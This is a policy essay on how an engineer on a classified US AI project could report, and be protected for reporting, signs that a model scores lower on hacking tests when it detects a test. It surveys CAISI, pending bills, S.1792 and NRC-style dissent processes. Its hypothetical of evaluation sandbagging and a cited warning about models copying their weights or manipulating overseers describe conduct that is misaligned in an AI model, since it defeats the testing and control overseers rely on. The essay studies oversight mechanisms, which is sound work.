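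### CAISI at the end of 2026

The existing center falls far short of this. The government recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), although the older abbreviation is still in use. It remains part of NIST, inside the Commerce Department, and no law specifically establishes it. In June, a House committee advanced a bill to put the center into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026), but none of the AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Until Congress acts, the administration can change the center's job or its place in the government on its own.

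The center's leadership has been unstable. Officials hired a director in April and fired that person within days, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. An engineer deciding whether to risk a career on a report would want to know who will be in charge when the investigation ends.

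The center has also moved closer to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information that three senior CAISI officials would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official gave poor coordination with the Commerce Department as the reason. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the White House could change or suppress inconvenient findings, while others think the move could bring the center more influence and money.

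Someone in CAISI who believed an engineer's warning might now be able to reach a senior White House official in a day. But that official may also be responsible for keeping the United States ahead in AI, and may take the warning as a request to fall behind. Going to an inspector general doesn't entirely avoid this problem. In October, according to Reuters, Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, AI czar and tasked him with coordinating efforts to maintain American leadership. The official who supervises the intelligence community's inspector general therefore also has a stake in AI's progress.

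CAISI's agreements with developers support testing in classified environments, so presumably some of its evaluators hold clearances. Those clearances would let them work on a classified model when an agency invites them, but wouldn't entitle them to enter a special access program or to see logs that a member of the program's staff wanted to show them. The center is known to work only with companies that agree to have their models tested, and a company's agreement to testing doesn't give its employees the protection of a rule that lets them report in confidence.

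The public can't easily judge how well CAISI does its existing job. The center has stopped publishing its research, and the administration has not made the wider testing arrangements public. Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that officials settled the details of the voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities in August, before discussing them with the companies. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the White House had not released the framework. There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but it is harder to see why the rules on who receives the results and what they must do with them should also be secret. An engineer would need to know those rules before trusting the process.

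### The regulators Congress is considering

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would put a stronger regulator in the Commerce Department: the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan draft; Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act; and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. MONITOR would require approval before a company released an advanced model. FRONTIER would set no binding federal safety standards. MONITOR and FRONTIER would rely on independent organizations for testing, while SAFE would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

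The bills' sponsors mostly describe reporting as a duty of companies. As outlined, the SAFE AI Act would require leading developers to report incidents, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The original FRONTIER Act also required developers to report incidents, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains. A company's duty to report won't help much if its managers sincerely believe there is nothing to report. In the hypothetical case, the company could truthfully state in its filing that the model had passed its official tests.

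SAFE's embedded evaluators would still be an improvement for staff, because the engineer could raise the problem with a government tester in the same building. For a classified project, Congress would have to give those evaluators clearances and guaranteed places on the access list, and state explicitly that staff may speak to them without a manager present. It would also have to state that the law covers models built under secret government contracts. Otherwise, a company might have evaluators watching its commercial products while its most sensitive work went on in a building they couldn't enter.

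Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. In the meantime, the secretary could have the power to halt a model but few evaluators to advise on when to use that power. None of the three bills has become law.

In July 2026 the administration was weighing an independent AI regulator outside the Commerce Department, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*. It would sit under the Securities and Exchange Commission and be modeled on the industry-funded organization that oversees stockbrokers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed a similar body funded by AI companies. Industry funding could attract better evaluators than government salaries can.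 But the arrangement would be awkward for classified projects, because the companies doing the work would fund the office that hears complaints about it, and the office's non-government staff would need special permission to receive the reports.

### Britain and the European Union

The American engineer could not lawfully report to either the British AI Security Institute or the EU's AI Office. Giving US secrets to a foreign body without the US government's approval would be a crime, even if everyone who received them held a high clearance in their own country. These bodies are more useful as examples of how to set up an office to receive such reports.

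Britain's AI institute has far more money than CAISI but is not much more independent. It started with £100 million, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and the Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The British institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and so answers to a minister. As a government body, it can in principle hold British classified material. But the Official Secrets Act 1989 requires officials and contractors to have lawful authority before they disclose protected information, even if their motives are good. An engineer on a secret British project could report to the institute only if the report fell within their official duties or they got permission first. British employment law also doesn't protect whistleblowers for disclosures that are themselves crimes.

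CAISI could copy part of the reporting tool that the European Commission opened for the EU's AI Office in November 2025. People who work with AI developers can use it to report suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act, and they can stay anonymous while answering follow-up questions through it. An equivalent on a classified American network would let evaluators ask which tasks showed the largest gap without learning who had sent the logs.

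The European tool is unsuitable for reporting military secrets. The AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes, and the EU's whistleblower law leaves member states' rules on classified information in force. The tool is also an online service, so nobody could lawfully use it to send classified information.

### Whether the institute could judge its partners

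An institute that knows enough to judge a project may have helped with it. CAISI could have designed or run the tests that the engineer thinks the model has fooled. Its evaluators would then be reviewing their own work, and might be slow to accept that it had failed. CAISI also relies on developers to provide their models voluntarily, and developers might share less if test visits turned into investigations.

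Some overlap is unavoidable because few people have the right skills. The institute could still keep its reporting office separate from its testing teams, and give each complaint to evaluators who had not worked on the model. A legal right to test models would help more, because companies could no longer withdraw access in response to an unwelcome finding. The objection would be much stronger if the institute had a duty to help the project succeed, or were funded from the project's budget.

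CAISI's position under a cabinet secretary is a bigger problem when that secretary supports the project. For a War Department or NSA contract, the commerce secretary is at least outside the chain of command that runs the work. This gives CAISI some independence, but it is fragile because both departments answer to the same president, and CAISI's head can be removed without the advance notice to Congress required for an inspector general. Congress could give CAISI's head a fixed term and require that serious warnings also go to the intelligence committees.

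CAISI's lack of authority might matter less if the rest of the government takes its advice. In June 2026, officials imposed export controls on Anthropic that led the company to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, Claims Journal reported. The government can evidently act fast against a commercial model, but export controls restrict who may access a technology and would do little about a model that never leaves a secure American facility. To stop such a project, CAISI would have to persuade the agency in charge or someone above it.

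### The engineer's report to CAISI

For now, the engineer should not take the logs to CAISI on their own initiative. The law that allows classified disclosures to an intelligence inspector general doesn't cover disclosures to CAISI, and CAISI's evaluators are unlikely to be on the program's access list. But if project leadership had already brought in CAISI to test the model, the engineer could probably raise the problem with those evaluators as part of normal work, within any limits the program had set on what they could see.

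Suppose instead that Congress had created a reporting office in CAISI, and that its evaluators already had clearances and access to the program. The engineer could call from a secure phone and meet an evaluator the next day. The evaluator could tell fairly quickly whether the logs justified a proper test, and could ask the engineer for the exact wording of the tasks.

CAISI would then need access to the model. It could run the tests at the project's site, which would keep the weights in one place but make CAISI dependent on staff who answer to the director. It could instead use its own secure facility, if it had one, but moving the weights would create another chance to steal them. If the director refused both, the quickest solution might be to involve the inspector general, who already has a right to the logs and could also press for a test.

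Testing might take a week or two. If the gap disappeared when evaluators changed the wording, the engineer would have a convincing answer and the project would have lost little time. If the gap remained, CAISI could give the White House a short technical assessment that would be much harder to dismiss than one employee's complaint. Under the Federation's plan, the center's director could take it directly to the national security adviser, and the president could order a pause the same day.

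The result could also be unclear. The gap might shrink without disappearing, or show up only on certain kinds of hacking task. The project director would argue for continuing while the evaluators did more work, and CAISI would have no power to require a pause. Its head would have to decide whether the incomplete evidence justified pushing for one, knowing how quickly the director hired in April had lost the job.

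## The case for legal protection: the AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Even if CAISI's evaluators confirmed everything the engineer had found, the company could still fire the engineer for telling them. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), S.1792, would bar employers from punishing people for lawfully reporting AI dangers. Anyone punished anyway could claim their job back and twice the pay they had lost. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the bill with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, sponsor a companion bill in the House, H.R.3460.

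### Why supporters want the bill

Supporters argue that AI companies know much more about the risks of their products than the government does, and that employees are often the only people who can inform it. Senator Chuck Grassley said in *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025) that too many people in AI feel unable to speak up when they see something wrong. Coons's office blamed restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements. Twenty-two groups later wrote to Senator Bill Cassidy, who chairs the committee responsible for the bill, to support it. In passages released by Grassley's office, they argued that insiders, not regulators, had consistently been among the first to warn about new technologies, often about conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal".

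Sayidali and colleagues give the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher who risked nearly $2 million in equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help them because the risks they feared weren't yet against the law.

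There is also some evidence from other industries. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites research in which whistleblowers uncovered 40 percent of fraud, compared with 16.5 percent for internal audits. A dangerous model may be harder for insiders to spot than fraud, which is illegal and usually leaves financial records, but they are still likely to see it before anyone else.

For cleared staff, the best argument for the bill is that people with no stake in the project would decide whether the company had retaliated. Employees of intelligence contractors already have some legal protection against reprisals, but they rely mainly on the executive branch to enforce it. Under S.1792, an employee could eventually take the company before a jury. The bill would also complement the other channels, because someone who reports a concern to an inspector general still works for the company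 and could face retaliation there.

### What a person may report

S.1792 protects reports about an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". A vulnerability is a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire a model at or near the state of the art. An engineer's report that a contractor kept such a model's weights on a poorly protected server would easily qualify. A violation is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

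Supporters value the bill mainly because it covers dangers as well as crimes. According to Sayidali and colleagues, federal law has used the "substantial and specific danger" standard for decades, and courts have not taken it to require a catastrophe. The worker also needs only a reasonable belief, so the engineer in the hypothetical case would not lose protection just because later tests showed that the wording of the tasks had caused the gap in scores. The engineer would still have to describe a fairly specific danger, for example that officials were about to connect the model to a sensitive network because they believed it was bad at hacking.

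The phrase "failure to appropriately respond" could undo much of this. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) want Congress to delete it. They wrote the paper for the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports AI insiders, and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a think tank. They support the bill but say this phrase is unprecedented in federal whistleblower law. As they read the phrase, a worker would have to establish both that a danger existed and that the employer had handled it badly. Since the bill doesn't define an appropriate response, the employer could argue that almost anything it had done was enough.

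In the hypothetical case, the project director read the logs, gave a reason for doubting them and decided to continue. The company would certainly call that an appropriate response. The phrase also creates a timing problem. When the engineer first brings the logs to the director, nobody has failed to respond yet, so on a strict reading the first warning might not count. A court would probably try to avoid such an odd result, but the engineer would have to sue to find out.

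Gitau and colleagues allow that the phrase may have been a harmless drafting choice. But Coons's office used similar words to describe the bill, which suggests that the sponsors chose it deliberately, perhaps to give companies a chance to fix a problem before employees reported it outside the company. The burden may also be lighter than the critique implies, because the engineer would only need to reasonably believe that the response was inadequate. Even so, deleting the phrase would do little harm, since the danger would still have to be substantial and specific.

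### Who may report, and to whom

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. Including former staff matters in classified work, where few companies hire for a given specialty and a bad reference from one of them could end a career. The bill forbids blacklisting and harassment as well as dismissal, demotion and suspension.

Outside evaluators have less secure legal protection. Gitau and colleagues describe researchers at independent testing organizations who examine an AI company's model under an unpaid partnership. These researchers are neither employees nor contractors of the company they might report. Congress has dealt with similar gaps before, for instance by protecting employees of federal contractors and subcontractors. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone an employer has given access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

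On a classified project, most outside testers probably work under paid contracts, so their own firm couldn't punish them for a lawful report. But the company that built the model could ask the testing firm to send someone else, or stop using the firm. Gitau and colleagues would also extend the ban on retaliation to any organization that can influence a person's work under a written contract, which should cover both cases.

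Safety researchers have a different problem, because finding faults is their job. Ganz and Koch warn that an employer may argue that researchers who report faults are only doing their work and so don't count as whistleblowers. They want the law to protect this "duty speech" explicitly. S.1792 has no such clause, which could leave OpenAI's cleared safety researchers unprotected.

Inside the company, a person can report to a supervisor or to a colleague who appears to have authority to investigate or fix the problem. Outside the company, they can report to the Attorney General, an "appropriate regulatory official", a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. The bill also protects people who testify or assist in investigations by Congress, the Justice Department or an appropriate regulatory or law enforcement agency.

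This list is broad, but it might leave out the two recipients most useful to the engineer. A company could argue that it excludes both CAISI, which is not a regulator, and the intelligence community's inspector general, who has no law enforcement powers yet. A judge might well reject the argument, particularly about the inspector general, but Congress could settle it by naming both. The engineer's original warning might also not count as an internal report if the project director were a government official rather than a company manager.

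### How a claim would work

A worker who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor, under procedures borrowed from an aviation safety law. The worker must show that the report was a contributing factor in the employer's decision, even if there were other reasons. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing without the report. If a company fired the engineer two months after the report and blamed a reorganization, it would need evidence such as a reorganization plan drawn up before the report. Gitau and colleagues would add a presumption, which California already has, that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation.

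If the Labor Department has not made a final decision within 180 days, and the worker has not caused the delay in bad faith, the worker can sue in federal court and ask for a jury.

Workers could easily miss the deadline for filing a claim. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* praises a minimum of three years for filing, but the bill's long limits apply to lawsuits. A worker can sue within six years of the retaliation or three years of learning the important facts, with a maximum of ten years. Before suing, the worker must file a complaint with the Labor Department, and the aviation law from which the bill borrows this step allows only 90 days to do so. Unless Congress writes in a longer period, an engineer who waited because they thought they had three years would probably lose the claim.

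A worker who wins gets reinstatement with the same seniority, twice the back pay owed with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. Suppose the engineer earns $280,000 a year in salary and $277,000 in equity, for a total of $557,000, the approximate median for Anthropic engineers in the self-reported data that Gitau and colleagues cite. If the engineer is out of work for 18 months, the lost salary is $420,000, which doubles to $840,000 before interest. If the engineer earned $160,000 elsewhere during that time, a court would probably subtract it before doubling, which would leave $520,000.

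The equity could be worth almost as much again. Eighteen months of it comes to $415,500, or $831,000 when doubled, which would bring the larger award to $1,671,000. But courts have not settled whether back pay includes equity an employee has not yet earned the right to keep. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to include this equity explicitly, because the uncertainty is worst for senior employees, who may also be best at spotting problems.

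Even the larger award would be small for a leading AI company. Gitau and colleagues note that a $600,000 payout would matter little to a company that spends $6 billion a year on stock compensation. They propose criminal penalties for managers who knowingly retaliate and fines of up to 1 percent of worldwide revenue for each violation, which would be up to $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion. They also want courts to be able to keep workers in their jobs during a case. The aviation procedures already partly provide for this, because the Labor Department can order reinstatement after its initial findings, before a full hearing.

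An employer could not use a contract to take away any of these rights or force a worker into arbitration. According to Sayidali and colleagues, this protection helps only people who have already come forward. A government audit in March 2026 found that broad nondisclosure agreements discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know they can't be enforced. Securities regulators can punish a company just for imposing such an agreement, and one case in fiscal year 2024 led to an $18 million penalty. A similar rule for AI would be useful, but it would not affect the secrecy agreement that cleared staff sign with the government.

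### When the work is classified

S.1792 has no clause on classified information. The bill protects a "lawful act", so it does not protect a disclosure that breaks the secrecy laws. Cleared staff would therefore need another law that allowed the disclosure. The engineer would have one when reporting to an intelligence inspector general by the approved method, but not when emailing the logs to a senator.

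The bill lists "any Member of Congress" as a recipient, so a company can't punish someone for a lawful report to a member, but the listing does not make the member a lawful recipient of secrets. Members get access to secrets by being elected, without going through the clearance process. The executive branch still decides what they need to know, and usually briefs only a few of them on special access programs. One secrecy statute, on codes and communications intelligence, makes an exception for information that a congressional committee lawfully demands, but an engineer who approaches a committee unasked is not responding to such a demand.

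Civil service law already protects many federal employees who give Congress certain classified information, as long as an agency outside the intelligence community classified it and it doesn't reveal intelligence sources or methods. Congress could add a similar clause for contractors' staff, which would help people who work on the War Department's models, though probably not those who work for the NSA.

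Supporters of the bill have not asked for an exemption from the secrecy rules. Gitau and colleagues would protect some disclosures to the press or public, but not if they involve classified information. They also want to protect workers on visas, but this would make little difference on classified projects because the government normally gives clearances only to citizens.

S.1792 would probably not protect government employees on the project. It defines an employer as a "person" engaged in commerce who pays for someone's work. Courts normally assume that "person" in a federal statute does not include the federal government, and they don't allow claims for money against the government unless Congress has clearly agreed to them. The NSA would therefore almost certainly not count as an employer under the bill, though the engineer's company would.

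That leaves a gap when an agency tells a company to get rid of someone. The company would still be liable, but the official who gave the order would not. Another bill, S.4631, addresses this by protecting contractors from retaliation that a federal employee orders. It would amend the law on defense contractors, among other changes, and passed the Senate on May 21, 2026, according to the Congressional Record (2026). According to a summary on Congress Docket, an earlier version, S.874, would also cover refusals to obey unlawful orders and extend protection to the intelligence community.

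According to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026), the House debated S.4631 on November 30. Members approved it by voice vote, but Representative Grothman, who had brought it to the floor, objected that too few members were present for a valid vote. The House postponed the decision.

S.1792 also does not create an office to receive reports or a secure way to send them, and it does not require recipients to do anything with them. Ganz and Koch think that any agency receiving AI reports should have access to technical experts. They point to European rules that require recipients to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Under S.1792, if the engineer made a lawful report and nobody read it, the company still could not legally retaliate, but the training would continue.

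### Clearances and secret evidence

Losing a clearance can be worse than losing a job, because no other company can then hire the person for classified work. The government decides who keeps a clearance, so a company can truthfully say it had to remove an engineer who lost one. S.1792 does not name clearance decisions among the forms of retaliation it forbids. A separate law prohibits officials from withdrawing a clearance as a reprisal, but it lets the person appeal only within the government, not sue.

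The Supreme Court's decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) makes courts unlikely to fill this gap. Thomas Egan lost his job at a submarine base after the Navy denied him a clearance, partly because of his criminal record. He appealed to the board that hears federal employees' cases. The Court ruled 5 to 3 that the board could check whether the job required a clearance and whether the Navy had followed its procedures, but not whether the Navy had been right to deny the clearance. The majority held that the president is responsible for protecting secrets as commander in chief, and that an outside board is badly placed to second-guess a prediction about whether someone will keep them.

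The Court left room for Congress to change this, writing that judges are reluctant to intervene in such matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". S.1792 does not specifically address clearances, so a court would probably follow *Egan*.

The engineer might still have a claim if a company manager had lied to the security office. In *Rattigan v. Holder* (2012), a federal appeals court said that an FBI employee could sue over retaliation if coworkers had reported information about him that they knew to be false. A court could then judge the coworkers' conduct without reviewing the security decision. S.1792 forbids companies to retaliate "directly or indirectly", which might well cover a manager's lie. The engineer would find it much harder to win if the manager had reported something true but trivial, such as a foreign trip that the engineer had declared late.

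The state secrets privilege is a separate obstacle. It lets the government keep evidence out of a lawsuit if revealing it would endanger national security. Under the modern rules, which the Supreme Court set out in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the head of the department responsible must personally claim the privilege, and a judge must decide whether there is a reasonable danger that the evidence would expose secrets. If the judge finds that there is, neither side can use the evidence. Only the government can claim the privilege, but it can do so even in a lawsuit between an engineer and a private company.

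The case may be able to continue without the evidence, but a judge can dismiss it if the worker can't prove the claim any other way, or if the company needs the secrets to present a valid defense. S.1792's high standard of proof for employers could therefore hurt workers. The more evidence a company needs to justify firing someone, the more plausibly it can say that it needs classified evidence.

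This happened to Sibel Edmonds, a contract translator for the FBI. She sued after the bureau ended her contract, saying it had done so because she reported security problems. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2004 after the government claimed the state secrets privilege. The Justice Department's inspector general, who could see the secret evidence, found that her allegations were at least a contributing factor in the bureau's decision. A worker would have to meet the same "contributing factor" test under S.1792.

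Many retaliation cases depend more on dates, emails and performance reviews than on the content of the report, and much of that material may be unclassified. Where the evidence is classified, an inspector general could help by writing an unclassified letter confirming that the engineer's complaint appeared credible. The letter would be good evidence that the engineer's belief was reasonable, without showing the jury the logs.

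### Where the bill stands

S.1792 has not advanced since May 2025, when the Senate referred it to the Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. The page lists only one of the committee's 23 members as a cosponsor. H.R.3460 has not become law either.

Public opposition does not seem to be the main reason. The Institute for Law & AI observed that even libertarian-minded commentators, such as Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Dean Ball, had reacted favorably to AI whistleblower bills. The bill may not be anyone's priority. Americans for Responsible Innovation endorsed it in 2025, but in a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, it and other groups left whistleblower protections out of their minimum demands and listed them among other measures that deserved attention (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

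Employers could still raise some reasonable objections. The bill defines AI so broadly that it covers most machine learning, including systems with no plausible link to a catastrophe. Someone who expected to lose their job for poor work could report a danger and then claim protection, and the company would have to pay for a defense even if it won. The reasonable-belief test would exclude some of these claims. On classified projects, security officials could object that cleared staff might take the list of recipients as permission to share secrets. That would be a good reason to add a clause on classified reports.

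In June 2026, Grassley and Coons tried to get nearly identical protections passed faster by filing them as amendment 6115 to the annual defense authorization bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Congressional Record (2026) for June 24 lists dozens of amendments to the bill, each "ordered to lie on the table", meaning senators had filed but not yet considered them. Most such amendments never get a vote. By October 6, the two chambers were reconciling their versions of the bill, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). It is unclear whether either version includes the whistleblower protections.

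The Great American AI Act, a draft by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, contains a weaker alternative. It would protect people who report violations of federal law, but not those who report dangers. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls this a serious defect and S.1792 the "gold standard". State laws already protect reports of illegal conduct, so Bullock thinks a federal version would add little. Oddly, Obernolte also sponsors the stronger bill in the House. Trahan's office has indicated it may be willing to fix the defect.

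The draft would also override some state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Bullock expects those laws to include California's SB 53, although general state whistleblower laws would survive. Some workers who can now report a catastrophic risk under state law might then have to show that somebody had broken a law.

SB 53 is narrower than S.1792 in most ways. It protects safety warnings only if they concern risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reported that late amendments reduced the number of people it protects, and the final law mainly covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Its remedies are also weaker. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs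 Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* contrasts California's law with the federal bill, which provides reinstatement, back pay and damages.

Unlike S.1792, California law requires large AI developers to run an anonymous internal reporting system and to send monthly updates to the person who made the report. This system would be a good model for a classified project if everyone who ran it were on the access list. But an engineer could not report a classified concern through the company's ordinary system, and no state can authorize people to share federal secrets.

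### The engineer's claim

Suppose S.1792 were already law and the engineer reported to the intelligence community's inspector general in early January. On March 1, the company dismisses the engineer and blames a reorganization. If the 90-day limit applies, the engineer has until May 30 to file a complaint with the Labor Department.

The engineer files on April 15. The complaint gives the dates of the report and the dismissal but omits any details of the model, because neither the engineer's lawyer nor the department's investigators are on the access list. The company replies that the bill does not name the inspector general as a recipient, and that the director responded appropriately by reading the logs. The engineer has good answers to both points, but they depend on how a judge reads wording that no court has interpreted.

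If the department has not made a final decision by October 12, the engineer can sue. A trial could easily be another year away, and the training run would probably be over by then. The lawsuit wouldn't make anyone retest the model. The right to sue would matter most in January, if the prospect of paying double back pay persuaded the company's managers to leave the engineer alone.

The engineer would be in a much weaker position if the government had suspended their clearance in February. The company could say it had no work that didn't require a clearance, and *Egan* would probably bar a court from reviewing whether the suspension was justified. Even if the engineer proved that the company had also meant to retaliate, a judge could not send them back to a project they were no longer allowed to enter.

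## The case for a dissent process and a board inside the project

An inspector general may need three weeks to get a complaint to Congress, and a lawsuit can take longer than the training run. Some dangers could develop much faster. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a powerful enough model might copy its own weights out of the data center or manipulate its overseers even before its training ends. If an engineer sees signs of this, only people already working on the project can respond in time.

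Most of the facts are also inside the project. The engineer's colleagues already have clearances and are on the access list. They know how the hacking tests work and could rerun them that afternoon. An internal process could therefore settle a technical dispute while an outside office was still arranging access.

Hastings-Woodhouse's design for a government-run AGI project requires reports, sets up a dissent process, lets staff halt training, and includes a board that can refuse to let the project continue. The design draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. Smaller classified projects could adopt most of it.

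### Required reports and emergency messages

The design's routine reports might be quarterly. Other reports would be triggered by growth in a model's "effective compute", which counts improvements in training methods as well as raw computing power. When Hastings-Woodhouse wrote in 2025, OpenAI's safety policy called for new tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. A 64-fold increase would therefore trigger six rounds of tests at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind.

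The rules would list the abilities that teams must report and specify the tests for finding them. The Biden administration's reporting rules for AI developers never required particular tests. If the list had included "scores differently when there are signs of a test", the engineer's team would have had to report the logs to the project's auditors and risk monitors as well as to its leaders, without anyone needing to complain.

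For dangers that can't wait for a scheduled report, Hastings-Woodhouse would adapt CRITIC, the government's system for urgent intelligence. NSA's *Did Anyone Tell the President?* traces the system to failures in the 1950s. When Israel attacked Egypt in 1956, an NSA alert took seven hours to leave the agency's building. A year later, President Eisenhower didn't learn of the Soviet satellite Sputnik until 24 hours after its launch. In 1958 he accepted a recommendation that critical information should reach the president within ten minutes of someone recognizing it, although no existing network was fast enough.

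Tidwell's *Notes on the Critic System*, a formerly secret CIA article, dates the system's start to July 21, 1958, a year earlier than Hastings-Woodhouse does. Most of the improvement in delivery times came in the first few months, when the average fell to about an hour and a half, though few messages arrived within ten minutes. The NSA finished a faster network later, by its 1961 deadline, so better procedures probably mattered at least as much as equipment.

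Under those procedures, the person in the field decided whether a message was critical, and critical messages went to all the main intelligence agencies at once. Officials in Washington could still evaluate them before passing them to the White House. Tidwell also describes early mistakes. One reporter addressed a message to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff personally, so nobody else could see it until someone woke the general and he released it. Another message ran to about 3,000 words, which would have taken half an hour to send at 100 words a minute.

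An AI version should therefore use short messages and a fixed list of recipients, so that no single person can hold up a warning. Hastings-Woodhouse would let contractors write the messages and would hold regular drills, as the State Department does for CRITIC. But a faster message wouldn't solve the engineer's problem, because the project director has already read the logs.

### Settling a technical dispute

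Some government dissent channels only make sure that leaders hear an objection, while others try to resolve it. The State Department's Dissent Channel, which dates from the Vietnam War, lets diplomats object to foreign policy and get a reply from senior officials. There is no hearing to decide who is right, which is reasonable when the dispute is about values or a prediction that nobody can check. The Energy Department's process is for technical disputes about safety, health and the environment. It is open to contractors, which matters because they run the department's nuclear weapons laboratories.

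Hastings-Woodhouse wants an AI project to resolve dissents, since the most important ones will probably be technical. The suggested model is the Differing Professional Opinion process at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects US nuclear plants. Under the rules that the NRC (2023) published, it works as follows:

1. An employee who disagrees with an established agency position normally tries to settle the matter informally first. If that fails, the employee files a written statement explaining the disagreement, its importance for safety and what could happen if the agency doesn't change course.
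2. A program manager screens the statement and may bring the two sides together to look for a quick solution.
3. If they can't agree, a panel reviews the case. It normally has three members, including one from a list the employee may supply. The chair usually comes from another office, and no member should have authority over the employee.
4. The panel and the employee agree on a summary of the issues. The panel then examines records, interviews people and writes a report. It can bring in experts from outside the agency.
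5. The head of the office that issued the disputed position normally makes the decision and must explain it in writing. The employee can appeal to the NRC's top manager or, in some cases, to its commissioners.

The last step would be a serious problem for the engineer. An NRC panel makes only recommendations, not the "final decision" that Hastings-Woodhouse writes of appealing, and the office head can reject them. If an AI project copied this rule, the project director could decide a dispute over the director's own order. The appeal would help, and an internal NRC review (2002) recommended adding one for employees, but contractors can't appeal under the 2023 rules. An AI project that relies on company staff would need to give them the same right to appeal and send the panel's report to someone above the director.

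An employee who wants to stay anonymous can give an unsigned statement to a manager or the program manager, who acts as a surrogate and relays questions and answers. The surrogate knows who the employee is, and the NRC warns that it can't always protect the employee's identity. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, the Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal whistleblower complaints, considers it "untested" whether whistleblower law protects employees who use dissent channels.

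The NRC keeps the complaint, the panel's report and the decision on file for 30 years. Staff can find closed cases on an internal website, although the agency limits access to sensitive ones and stores classified records in a separate system. An AI project could keep similar files on its secure network. Later panels could then check whether someone had already reported the same fault, and leaders would find it harder to deny having received a warning.

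Good records also help Congress. In September 2026, two senior Democrats, Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, wrote to the NRC to request every staff dissent about its current overhaul of nuclear regulation, with management's responses (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). Members of Congress could make the same request of an AI project, but they would need a secure way to read the answer.

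Some evidence suggests that NRC panels are willing to contradict managers. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Obstruction of Injustice* describes two cases of this. In one, concerning the Columbia Generating Station, a panel supported a claim that the agency had improperly dismissed safety concerns. In the other, a staff member thought the NRC had been too harsh on the Cooper nuclear plant in Nebraska, and the panel agreed that the agency's actions lacked justification. Two cases can't show how often dissenters succeed, but it is encouraging that panels have faulted the agency for being too strict as well as too lenient.

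The NRC used to aim to finish cases within 135 business days, or about six months, and didn't always succeed. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that the target is now 11 to 21 business days. Staff assigned to a case will work on nothing else, and the agency will use a new screening tool to direct more effort to cases that matter more for safety. It had tried the new approach only twice, both times in a related process for disputes over draft decisions, and those cases took an average of 7.5 business days.

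Staff use the two processes about ten times a year or less, so a dissent process need not overwhelm an AI project. The screening tool would need care, because a screener who wrongly rated the engineer's logs as minor could prevent anyone from examining them properly. Even 11 business days is a long time if the model might be dangerous now.

### The power to halt training

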